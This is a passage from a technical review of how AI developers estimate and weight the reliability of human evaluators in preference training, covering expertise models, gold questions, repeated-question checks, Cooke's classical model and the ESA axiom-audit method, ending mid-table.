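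The low-scoring group's 66% accuracy and 45% repeat rate are hard to reconcile. Someone who is right 66% of the time, and judges afresh each time, should repeat at least 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of their judgements. Even someone guessing at random would repeat 50%. The 45% may be due to chance in a tiny sample, or the participants may have changed their approach between rounds.

This experiment deserves little weight for other reasons too. The researchers don't report how many people were in each group, and a single PhD student in psychology wrote all the expert labels. Alsagheer and colleagues credit the better performance to "legal experts" and contrast them with the general population, although they had formed the groups with a rationality test. The screening test also used the same kind of question as the labeling task, so even a large and careful version of the experiment would show only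 that people who are good at rationality questions are good at marking answers to them. That would support testing candidates on the subject they will judge, but not using a general reasoning test to select people to judge medical advice or computer code.

### Learning who knows what

Testing every candidate on every subject quickly becomes impractical, so researchers have tried to learn each evaluator's areas of expertise from the labels. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* (2010) estimates the true labels together with each annotator's expertise, which can vary with the data being labeled. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to fine-tuning a language model to reproduce people's annotations, rather than to learning from comparisons. They estimate each annotator's expertise while training the model, and can also estimate it separately for each task.

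Czempin and colleagues (2025) do the same for preferences. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, their method gives evaluator i an expertise coefficient β_i(s), which depends on the context s, and learns it together with the reward model:

$$P_i(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(s)\,(r(s,y_1)-r(s,y_2))\big), \qquad \beta_i(s) \ge 0$$

Suppose the better answer always scores 1 point higher. An evaluator who is right 95% of the time on chemistry and guesses on law then has β = 3 on chemistry and β = 0 on law. A label's effect on the scores is proportional to β, so this evaluator's chemistry labels have a strong effect and the law labels have none.

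Because β can't be negative, the method also avoids the problem of two mirror-image solutions, since reversing all the reward scores would require negative coefficients to fit the same labels. But this constraint assumes that no evaluator is systematically wrong, because the lowest coefficient an evaluator can get is zero. If most people who label legal questions share a mistake, the reward model learns it, and the evaluators who make it get higher coefficients. As their one external check, Czempin and colleagues use a trusted subset of the data to choose which saved version of the model to keep. This can rule out a version that has learned the mistake, but only if another version hasn't and the trusted data covers the subject.

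Letting expertise vary by subject creates another ambiguity. Suppose each evaluator chooses one medical answer over another 55% of the time. The two answers could be nearly equally good (a gap of 0.2) and the evaluators fairly competent (β = 1), or one answer could be much better (a gap of 2) and the evaluators barely able to tell (β = 0.1). The gap times β is 0.2 in both cases, so the formula predicts the same labels. Unless the model restricts how β can vary, labels can show the evaluators' relative skill at medicine but not their absolute skill.

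The difference matters a great deal in training. With τ = 0.2, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 22,000. A short medical test before the work starts would help decide between the two explanations by showing directly whether the evaluators can recognise a clearly better answer.

### Sending questions to specialists

A developer who knows what each evaluator is good at can choose who gets each question, as well as reweight the labels. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested how much this could help. They simulated four evaluators for each of two robot-control tasks. Each evaluator had a specialty, a region of the robot's behaviour where β was high, and became less reliable the further a comparison was from it. They then trained the robots with PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally,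 and sent each comparison either to a random evaluator or to the one with the highest β for that comparison.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman also varied how they picked the comparisons. The usual way is to ask about pairs for which several copies of the reward model make different predictions. But if the two clips in a pair come from different specialties, none of the evaluators can compare them well. (A doctor and a lawyer could have the same difficulty with a question about whether a doctor is legally liable for a drug's side effects.) To avoid such pairs, Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried asking about clips that resembled each other, and then combining the two criteria. The table shows average final scores over five runs, out of a possible 1,000.

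| Who answers | Pairs chosen for | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random evaluator | Disagreement | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert evaluator | Disagreement | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert evaluator | Similarity | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert evaluator | Both | 794 | 939 |

For walking, choosing the right evaluator more than tripled the score. The improvement in balancing the pole is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was above 330 for both random and expert evaluators, so five runs of each could differ by 360 points by chance. Asking only about similar clips seems to have hurt performance on this task, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that such pairs may provide too little information.

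In these experiments, the researchers gave the algorithm each evaluator's true β. They point out that this would be impossible with real people, whose expertise a developer has to estimate. The results therefore show how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help on two simple tasks, and a developer working from a short entry test should expect a smaller benefit.

The most accurate evaluator isn't always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that less rational evaluators, meaning those with a lower β, are often more informative. This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. An evaluator with β = 10 picks the better answer practically every time, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 3, so the labels show which answer is better but not by how much. An evaluator with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time when the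 gap is 1 and 95% when the gap is 3, so enough labels from such evaluators show the size of the gap.

This advantage depends on knowing β, as Barnett and colleagues assume. Otherwise, 73% could equally mean a gap of 2 and an evaluator with β = 0.5. It also applies only to evaluators whose mistakes are random, not to someone who always picks the longer answer. In more recent work, Freedman and colleagues combine rationality, expertise and cost in one model for deciding whom to ask. Cost matters because a specialist's label is usually more expensive.

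Sending each question to the single best person also removes the overlapping labels that consensus methods require. If one lawyer labels every legal question, comparing labels can't reveal that lawyer's biases.

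## Testing evaluators with known answers and repeated questions

Even if one lawyer labels every legal question, a developer can check that lawyer's work. Another expert can judge some of the same comparisons, the lawyer can judge some of them twice, or the developer can mix in *gold questions*, which have known right answers. Unlike an entrance test, these checks can help show whether evaluators are still reading carefully after hundreds of comparisons.

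### Careful or guessing

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, start from a simple model of an evaluator. On each comparison, the evaluator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful evaluator chooses answer A with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers A. Overall, the evaluator chooses A with probability

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

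If 90% of people prefer A and η = 0.8, the probability that an evaluator picks A is 82%. η differs between evaluators, and the developer wants to estimate it for each one. A single label for B is only weak evidence of a low η, because a careful evaluator may be among the 10% who prefer B.

Suppose an expert judges the same comparison and chooses A with probability p_e. The two agree if both choose A or both choose B. Adding up these chances and averaging over items gives

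$$P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The number c̄ measures how much an expert check reveals about an evaluator's carefulness. If careful people and the expert each choose the better answer 90% of the time, c̄ is 0.64. An evaluator who is always careful then agrees with the expert on 82% of items, and one who guesses on a fifth of them agrees on 76%. If careful people and the expert choose the better answer only 73% of the time, as they would at a score gap of 1, c̄ falls to 0.21. Agreement is then 61% for the careful evaluator and 58% for the one who sometimes guesses.

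Telling 61% from 58% takes a lot of data. By a rough calculation, a developer who accepts a 5% risk of failing the careful evaluator and a 5% risk of passing the other one needs about 440 checks in the first case and about 5,800 in the second.

Liu, Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation for four preference datasets, using reward models, human ratings or GPT-4's ratings to estimate how one-sided the preferences were. PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback needed 100 to 500 checks to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the test can use the exact share of people who prefer each answer. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer checks because most of its preferences were clear. Testing an evaluator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week would mean checking a few hundred of them every week. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out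 that a company that could afford this many expert judgements could have the experts label the data instead.

### Asking the same person again

Their alternative is a test–retest check on some of each evaluator's own comparisons. An evaluator who guesses will match the earlier choice half the time. A careful evaluator will nearly always match it, except for a chance δ/2 of changing their mind:

$$P(\text{repeats own choice}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

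The population's preferences don't appear in this formula, so someone with unusual but stable tastes repeats their choices as often as anyone else, even on questions that split the population evenly. If δ = 0.02, an evaluator who is always careful repeats 99% of choices, and one who guesses on a fifth of items repeats 89%. About 50 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart.

In both formulas, the uncertainty in the estimate of η is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checks and to the coefficient of η. Repetition therefore needs fewer samples than the expert check when 1 − δ is greater than c̄. In simulations, repetition made fewer errors than the ideal expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. Its advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most preferences were close to evenly split.

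But Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed values for δ and did not measure it. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If they had all judged every pair carefully, δ would be 0.64 and the multiplier for η would be 0.36. In the OpenAI and Anthropic projects where evaluators agreed with researchers 63% to 77% of the time, the corresponding figure for the expert check (c̄η) lies between 0.26 and 0.54. These were different people doing different tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which check is better, but they do show that repetition could easily lose its advantage when people's preferences are weak or a few days pass between the two judgements. A shorter delay would raise the repeat rate, but partly because evaluators remember what they clicked.

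The formula also assumes that an evaluator who judged an item carefully once will do so again. If attention varies at random, the evaluator has to be careful both times, and η² replaces η. With δ = 0, an evaluator with η = 0.8 then repeats 82% of choices, not 90%, and a developer who applied the original formula would estimate η as only 0.64.

A more serious problem is that the model does not account for bias. The table compares four evaluators on items where careful people and the expert each choose the better answer 90% of the time. As in earlier examples, the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and δ is 0.02.

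| Evaluator | Agrees with the expert | Repeats own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 82% | 99% |
| Guesses on 40% of items | 69% | 79% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 58% | 100% |

Repeating questions again favours the evaluator who judges answers by their length. Tying pay to consistency even encourages this behaviour, because a simple rule such as "pick the longer one" is the easiest way to be consistent. The expert check catches this evaluator unless the expert also prefers long answers.

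The two checks are therefore more useful together. Low scores on both suggest guessing. A high repeat rate with low agreement means the evaluator is applying a consistent standard that the expert doesn't share, though the rates alone don't show whether that standard reflects a bias or an honest difference of opinion.

### Gold questions

Expert checks are inefficient mainly because so many comparisons are close calls. A developer can avoid this by checking evaluators only on comparisons with a clear answer, known as gold questions. If 99% of careful people choose the right answer and the expert always does, c̄ is 0.98, the same multiplier as for repetition with δ = 0.02. About 50 gold questions are as informative as 5,800 close calls. Unlike repetition, they can also expose a bias, but only if the bias favours the wrong answer in some of them. For example, someone who always picks the longer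 response will pass if the longer response is always the right choice.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for gold questions. The answer should be highly certain, because when careful people disagree on a question, a wrong answer doesn't indicate carelessness. Gold questions should also have the same form as ordinary ones. Otherwise evaluators can spot them, concentrate on them and guess on the rest.

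To find gold questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues run a reward model over the comparisons waiting for labels. The model's scores give a probability P that people prefer the first answer, and the certainty of the comparison is 2 × |P − ½|. A score gap of 1 gives a certainty of 0.46, and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. The comparisons with the highest certainty become gold questions, which look like ordinary items because they come from the same dataset. The researchers tested this method with a Skywork reward model on six datasets. On most of them, the model matched over 90% of the recorded preferences among the most certain tenth of comparisons. Two other reward models gave similar results.

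That still leaves room for some wrong answer keys, so they suggest having experts review the candidates. This review matters more than you would guess from the accuracy figures. If the reward model has learned to favor long answers, its most confident predictions will be for comparisons in which the better answer is also longer. Evaluators who just pick the longer answer would then find the test easiest, even though it should catch them. An expert who checks only whether each answer is right wouldn't notice the problem, because they all are. The developer has to look at the set as a whole and add questions in which the correct answer is short, blunt or a refusal.

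### Gold questions against attention checks

Surveys often use a more obvious check, an instruction such as "please select the first option". Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety people each judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were checks. For 45 participants, the checks were ordinary-looking gold questions chosen using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus worth half as much if they got both checks right.

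The experimenters then looked at accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good annotators, but their results support this only weakly. With seven comparisons per person, 11.1 points is less than one extra mistake. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and even if half of each group had passed, chance alone would typically make the gaps differ by about 5 points.

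The instructions may also have confused some careful participants. The task was to choose the safer response, but one instruction told participants to select a response that explained how to upset a former partner with hurtful posts. Participants who took the task seriously had a reason to ignore that instruction and so fail the check.

Gold questions can also train evaluators if they learn immediately whether they answered correctly. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk draw a box around every face in a photograph. They tried five common ways of improving the work, including higher pay for crowded pictures, bonuses and splitting the task into parts. Only feedback on gold questions helped, and its best version raised accuracy by about 7%.

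Whether a box is around a face is a matter of fact, so the feedback taught workers to do the task better. With preferences, the same feedback would also teach evaluators what the developer prefers. They would agree with the answer key more often whether or not their other labels became more accurate, and people with a different but reasonable view would learn to hide it.

### Passing the check without doing the work

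Gold questions work only if evaluators can't recognise them. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that when the pool of gold questions is small, the same ones recur and workers flag them. Suppose an evaluator recognises 80% of the gold questions, answers those correctly and flips a coin on everything else. This evaluator gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the gold questions right, so a developer who trusted the result would estimate η at 0.8, even though it is zero on ordinary items.

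Repeated questions have the same weakness, since an evaluator who sees a comparison for the second time knows that it is a check. A large pool of questions that changes often guards against this. Using a reward model to select questions makes such a pool practical, as does the method of Oleson and colleagues, who generate new gold questions by altering items that already have trusted labels.

An evaluator can also paste every comparison into a chatbot and submit its choice. The checks so far are not well suited to catching this. A chatbot doesn't get tired, so its choices may well be more consistent than a person's. Gold questions chosen by a reward model are especially weak, because they are the questions on which an AI model is most likely to agree with people. And if several evaluators use the same chatbot, a consensus method such as Dawid and Skene's will treat their shared mistakes as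 evidence that they are all accurate.

If evaluators take their labels from a chatbot, the labels may not be bad, but the developer is paying for human judgement and getting an AI model's preferences, including any biases that the human labels were supposed to correct. One possible check is a set of gold questions that careful people get right and current chatbots get wrong. The developer would have to keep replacing the questions as chatbots improve.

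### Checking people nobody hired

Chatbot users are a much larger source of labels than paid evaluators, and they know better than anyone what they wanted from their question. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Because users write the questions themselves, a developer can't insert questions with known answers or ask for the same judgement twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, found a way round this, which is to generate the two answers with two models of unequal quality. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which an attentive user would choose the stronger model's answer. The careful-or-guessing model then implies that a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

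$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model with probability μ = 0.74, that user will choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, while a user who clicks at random will choose it in about 25. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, and how attentiveness varies across users, with the same kind of alternating algorithm that Dawid and Skene used.

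μ can't be determined from the choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly guessing (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest that engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, after which the method can cover any number of users.

The test used 400 simulated users, who each labelled 50 comparisons. Labels from the 80% of users estimated to be most attentive were then used to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before training.

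| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | All users | Top 80% by estimate | Users chosen by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model, as the formula predicts, because attentive and careless users then behave alike. With the first pair of models, filtering also helped by 1 to 6 percentage points in three further tests that used other questions or a different mix of users.

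The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. When attentive, they chose whichever answer a reward model scored higher, and otherwise they chose at random. Real users are more varied, which matters because the filter can favor users who prefer the stronger model. If μ is the same for everybody and everybody labels the same number of comparisons, ranking users by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they chose the stronger model. Keeping the top 80% then removes the fifth of users who chose it least often.

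Some of those users will be careless, but others may have good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers, for example because they are shorter. If the stronger model tends to write more, a user who always picks the longer answer will look very attentive.

Users also ask about different things. Suppose μ is 0.8 on average but only 0.55 for people who mostly want small talk, which both models do well. A fully attentive user from this group chooses the stronger model 55% of the time, so the formula with μ = 0.8 gives them an attentiveness of only 0.17. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the question into account. Either would help here, but not with the preference for length.

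### Do checkable questions predict the rest?

All tests with known answers assume that people who do well on the test will also do well on questions nobody can check. The Prolific experiment can't confirm this, because its seven other comparisons also had fairly clear answers. It showed at most that people who get some easy questions wrong also get others wrong.

Risk analysts have studied the same assumption for decades. When data about a danger are missing, they ask experts to estimate the unknown quantities and then combine the estimates. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, the experts also answer calibration questions, which come from their own field and have true values that are known or become known later (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019).

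Experts state a range for each quantity, and the method scores the ranges in two ways. *Calibration* measures whether the ranges contain the true value as often as the expert claims. If an expert gives twenty ranges with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. *Informativeness* is higher for narrower ranges, since a very wide range is almost certain to contain the true value. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

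Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so professional standing was a poor guide to accuracy. Overall, combined judgments were more accurate and more informative when experts were weighted by performance than when they were weighted equally.

In an early test of the method, Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 cases, and performance weights did better in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same calibration questions and the same formula to set the weights and to judge the result. The result therefore doesn't show that performance weights would do better on other questions.

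A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and judges them on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* does this for the 33 later studies. In 32 of them, performance weights had come out ahead when the same questions were used for both steps. The paper splits the calibration questions because the true values of what the experts were hired to estimate are rarely available. Supporters of the method take such studies as evidence that its advantage extends to new questions. But the held-out questions are also calibration questions, so the results show only that success on some checkable questions predicts success on others. Developers need to assume that it also predicts success on questions that can't be checked.

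The designer of a simulation can supply the answers that are missing in practice. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), eight simulated experts answered 20 calibration questions and then 40 new ones. Weighting the experts by performance, without optimising the cutoff, reduced error on the new questions to 81–87% of the error with equal weights. Optimising the cutoff, which is meant to improve the result, put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gave little or no improvement over equal weights.

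This is a reason for a developer with a short test to adjust trust weights gradually instead of keeping only the top scorers. Small differences between scores mean very little. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. However, the simulation drew its new questions from the same process as the calibration questions, so its design guaranteed that performance would carry over, and it tested only how well the weights make use of that.

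Performance is less likely to carry over when the subject changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's approach to language models instead of human experts. Giving each model a single weight worked well as long as the model's quality was similar across subjects. Giving each model a separate weight for each subject had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable models.

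Cooke's calibration questions are also harder than gold questions. Most professionals do badly on them, whereas Liu, Cai and colleagues choose gold questions because their answers are obvious. The evidence for the classical model therefore offers little support for using easy gold questions to measure skill. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task would probably have passed a test of obvious questions, yet they were wrong about the trained model's answers more than half the time.

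Easy gold questions test attention reasonably well. To test skill, a developer needs hard questions whose answers someone has established slowly, by running many tests on a program or reading a long document without a time limit. Such questions are expensive to produce, and more time would not settle many of the judgements that matter in preference training, such as whether a reply to a distressed user was kind enough.

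## Auditing evaluators with sparse safety axioms

A *sparse safety axiom* is a fixed, checkable rule, called sparse because it applies to too few outputs to train a model on. Such a rule can sometimes supply a known answer without an expert. For example, if a model must never tell people to mix bleach with ammonia, an evaluator makes a mistake by preferring an answer that does so over one that doesn't. A developer can spot this mistake in the evaluator's ordinary work, without writing a test question.

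Ghasemi and Crowley's method, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), uses such rules to set trust weights. They published it as a preprint in February 2026. Evaluators in ESA score each action instead of comparing two answers.

### The Social MDP

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which a program, the *agent*, takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to another state. In 2024, Abel and colleagues criticised three of this model's assumptions, which they called dogmas. Ghasemi and Crowley add a fourth, that the reward the agent receives is the true one. This is safe to assume when a physics simulator calculates the reward from a robot's speed, but not when the reward is a person's opinion.

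Their Social MDP therefore separates the true reward from the people who report it:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R^*, \mathcal{E}, \gamma \rangle$$

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At each step, the agent receives one score from each evaluator in the set E instead of the latent reward R*. Each score has a systematic bias b_m that can vary with the state and the action.

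The bias term defines three types of evaluator:

- A *truthful* evaluator has b_m ≈ 0.
- A *sycophantic* evaluator has b_m ∝ π, where π is the agent's policy. This evaluator adds points for whatever the agent already tends to do, regardless of R*.
- An *adversarial* evaluator has b_m ≈ −C·R*, so the reported score is about (1 − C)·R* plus noise. At C = 1 the scores contain only noise, and at C = 2 they are the exact reverse of the truth.

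Adversaries in this sense need not be malicious. One example in the paper is a lazy annotator who rewards shortcuts.

The *axiom signal* z_t is the value a rule assigns to what the agent has just done. Ghasemi and Crowley give hard safety constraints, physical constants and logical facts as examples of axioms, since these hold whatever the evaluators think. R* covers everything people want from the agent and is too complex to write down, which is why developers collect feedback. An axiom covers only a small part of R* and is easy to check.

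The agent uses z_t only to test evaluators, not to learn its policy. In the paper's first experiment, the axiom covers four dangerous squares on a grid of 100. An agent trained on the axiom alone would learn to avoid those squares but not where to go instead. The evaluators have to supply that information, and the axiom helps the agent decide which of them to trust. Unlike Constitutional AI, in which an AI model produces new feedback from written principles, ESA produces no feedback of its own.

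### Why a better learner does worse

An agent's *regret* is the total reward it has lost by not always taking the best action. A good learning algorithm makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T. When the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, standard algorithms guarantee that regret grows no faster than √(T ln T).

That guarantee applies only to the scores the agent sees. Suppose the average score is highest for an action a_soc, while the latent reward is highest for a different action a*, and a_soc is worse than a* by Δ in latent reward. Proposition 1 of the paper is that any agent with this guarantee on the average score has

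$$\text{latent regret} \;\ge\; T\Delta - O\big(\sqrt{T\ln T}\big)$$

The proof works by counting steps. Whenever the agent takes an action other than a_soc, it loses at least δ in observed score, where δ is the gap in observed score between a_soc and the next-best action. Its total observed loss is limited, so it can't do this often. On all the other steps, it takes a_soc and loses Δ in latent reward.

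In the earlier example of evaluators who favour caution, the cautious answer scores 0.3 points higher than the direct one on average but is really 0.5 points worse, so δ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.5. If the agent's observed regret is √(T ln T), it has chosen the direct answer at most about 690 times after 5,000 steps, so at least 86% of its choices were wrong. After 500,000 steps, at least 98% were wrong. By learning well from the scores, the agent ends up losing almost 0.5 points per step, compared with 0.25 if it ignored them and flipped a coin.

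Ghasemi and Crowley call this permanent gap *objective decoupling*. The same argument applies to any other way of combining the scores, such as the median, if the combined score favours the wrong action.

### How an audit changes the weights

ESA starts by giving each of the M evaluators a trust weight of 1/M. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and every evaluator m gives a score y_m.
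2. With a small probability p_axiom, the agent carries out an audit by looking up the axiom signal z for its action.
3. In an audit, each evaluator's loss is the distance between their score and the axiom signal, ℓ_m = |y_m − z|.
4. The agent multiplies each weight by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the loss, w_m ← w_m·exp(−ηℓ_m), where η is the update rate.
5. It divides all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
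6. Whether or not there was an audit, it calculates a trusted reward r̂ = Σ w_m y_m and passes this to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Suppose there are ten evaluators and the agent steps into lava. The true value and the axiom signal are both −50. Two evaluators report −50, and the other eight report −1. The two have a loss of 0, so their weights don't change in step 4. The eight have a loss of 49, so with η = 0.5 the agent multiplies their weights by e^(−24.5), or about 2 in 100 billion.

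The same eight evaluators also give +10 to a square called candy, whose true value is −0.1. The table shows how the audit affects both squares.

| | Weight of each of the eight | Weight of each of the two | Trusted reward for lava | Trusted reward for candy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 0.1 | 0.1 | −10.8 | 7.98 |
| After the audit | 0.00000000001 | 0.5 | −50 | −0.1 |

The agent stops relying on the candy scores because the evaluators who gave them were wrong about lava. No axiom covers the candy, and nobody audited its scores, so this is source-level filtering based only on who gave the feedback. It works here because the same evaluators play down lava and praise candy.

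One audit is enough in this example only because the lava penalty is so large. If scores ran from 0 to 1 and the loss were 0.98 instead of 49, the audit would multiply the eight evaluators' weights by 0.61. Their combined share of the weight would fall only from 80% to 71%, and it would take ten such audits to bring it down to 3%. The right value of η therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

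Past losses also have a lasting effect on the weights. Step 5 rescales all the weights equally, so the ratio between two evaluators' weights changes only when one has a larger loss than the other. An evaluator who starts telling the truth stops losing weight relative to the others, but regains it only if others do worse in later audits.

### What the theorems claim

Honest evaluators can also disagree with an axiom if their scores or the axiom signal are noisy. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore don't require perfect agreement, but a condition called *informational dominance*. If l_m is evaluator m's expected loss in an audit, it requires a margin γ > 0 (not the discount factor) such that

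$$\min_{m \,\in\, \text{biased}} l_m \;-\; \max_{m \,\in\, \text{truthful}} l_m \;\ge\; \gamma$$

Every truthful evaluator must do better in audits than every biased evaluator, by at least γ.

Under this condition, Proposition 2 states that the biased evaluators' combined weight shrinks exponentially with the number of audits t:

$$W_{\text{bias}}(t) \;\le\; \frac{\text{number of biased evaluators}}{\text{number of truthful evaluators}}\; e^{-\eta\gamma t}$$

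The proof tracks the ratio of the biased evaluators' total weight to the truthful evaluators' total weight. All evaluators start with the same weight, so the ratio initially equals the number of biased evaluators divided by the number of truthful ones. Each audit multiplies the ratio by at most e^(−ηγ).

With eight biased and two truthful evaluators, and with η = 0.5 and γ = 1, the bound after t audits is 4e^(−0.5t). It is about 0.03 after ten audits and 0.0002 after twenty. If the agent audits one step in ten, ten audits take about 100 steps.

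This is why the method still works when most evaluators are biased. Truthful evaluators catch up once the exponential cancels the starting ratio of biased to truthful evaluators, which takes about three audits when the ratio is 4 to 1 and about nine when it is 99 to 1.

The paper's main theorem is about adversaries who know they are being watched and tell smaller lies. It assumes that the axiom signal is an unbiased estimate of R*, with an average error of σ. This is more than the lava rule provides, since that rule is silent about most squares. A truthful evaluator who reports R* exactly then has an expected loss of σ. For an adversary whose scores differ from R* by δ_bias on average,

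$$\mathbb{E}\,|r_{\text{adv}} - z| \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,|r_{\text{adv}} - R^*| - \mathbb{E}\,|z - R^*| \;=\; \delta_{\text{bias}} - \sigma$$

To avoid losing influence relative to truthful evaluators, the adversary needs a loss of at most σ. That requires δ_bias − σ ≤ σ, so δ_bias ≤ 2σ. An evaluator with a larger bias loses influence exponentially fast.

For example, suppose the axiom signal is off by 2 points on average. An adversary whose scores are off by 5 has an expected loss of at least 3, compared with 2 for a truthful evaluator. To avoid a higher expected loss than the truthful evaluator, the adversary must keep its scores within 4 points of the truth. Ghasemi and Crowley call the outcome a "Truthful Nash Equilibrium", in which no adversary can gain by lying more. Whether a lie of up to 2σ is harmless depends on how close the competing actions are in value.

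### The experiments

Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA in three simulations. In each, they knew R* and used it to judge the agent's behaviour. Each seed in the table is an independent repetition of the experiment.

| | Gridworld | Hopper | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal, avoid lava | Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Find the best of ten options |
| Length of training | 5,000 episodes | 50,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
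| Seeds | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Biased evaluators | 80% | 80% | 80%, also varied from 0% to 100% |
| Chance of an audit per step | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Update rate η | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The simulations compared ESA with an agent that learned from the average score. Depending on the simulation, they also compared it with the median score, Dawid–Skene, or an agent that imitated the majority.

**Gridworld.** The agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The goal, in a corner, is worth 20 points, the four lava squares in the centre cost 50, and every ordinary step costs 0.1. The biased evaluators report +10 for the candy square and −1 for lava, as in the worked example. (The paper calls them sycophants, though their false scores are fixed and do not depend on the agent's policy.)

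The agents that learned from the average and from the median both went for the candy. With 80% of the scores false, the median is +10 for candy and −1 for lava, so lava looks even less dangerous than it does with the average of −10.8. ESA learned the safe route after a short adjustment period in which audits exposed the false lava scores.

The agent had to enter the lava to find out which evaluators were lying about it. If the axiom applies only to lava and one step in ten is audited, this takes about ten visits on average, which are harmless in a simulation.

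**Hopper** is a standard simulated one-legged robot. R* is its forward speed plus 1 point for each step it stays up, minus a small penalty for effort. Eight of the ten evaluators are lazy and score it −|v|, where v is its speed, so they prefer it to stand still.

If the robot hops at a speed of 2, the truthful evaluators give it about 3 points and the lazy ones give it −2, for an average of −1. If it stands still, the truthful evaluators give it 1 and the lazy ones give it 0, for an average of 0.2. The agent trained on the average therefore learned to stand still. The ESA agent learned to hop at a speed above 2, about as well as an agent trained directly on R*, and the lazy evaluators' weight fell towards zero.

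The paper describes the axiom here as a check that the robot makes progress when it exerts effort. However, its settings list the latent reward itself as the internal signal, which would make the audits far more informative than a simple rule would. With that signal, auditing works even while the robot stands still, because lazy evaluators report 0 when the true value is 1. If we ignore noise, 120 audits with a loss of 1 each would reduce the lazy evaluators' combined weight to about 1%. At one audit every ten steps, that takes 1,200 of the 50,000 steps.

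In the bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options and tries to learn which is best, with no states or movement involved. Ghasemi and Crowley combined ESA with UCB, which picks the option with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. With 80% of evaluators biased, Dawid–Skene's regret grew linearly and was no better than the plain average's, while ESA's regret grew more and more slowly.

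They also varied the share of biased evaluators.

| Biased evaluators | Dawid–Skene | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Low regret | Slightly higher regret |
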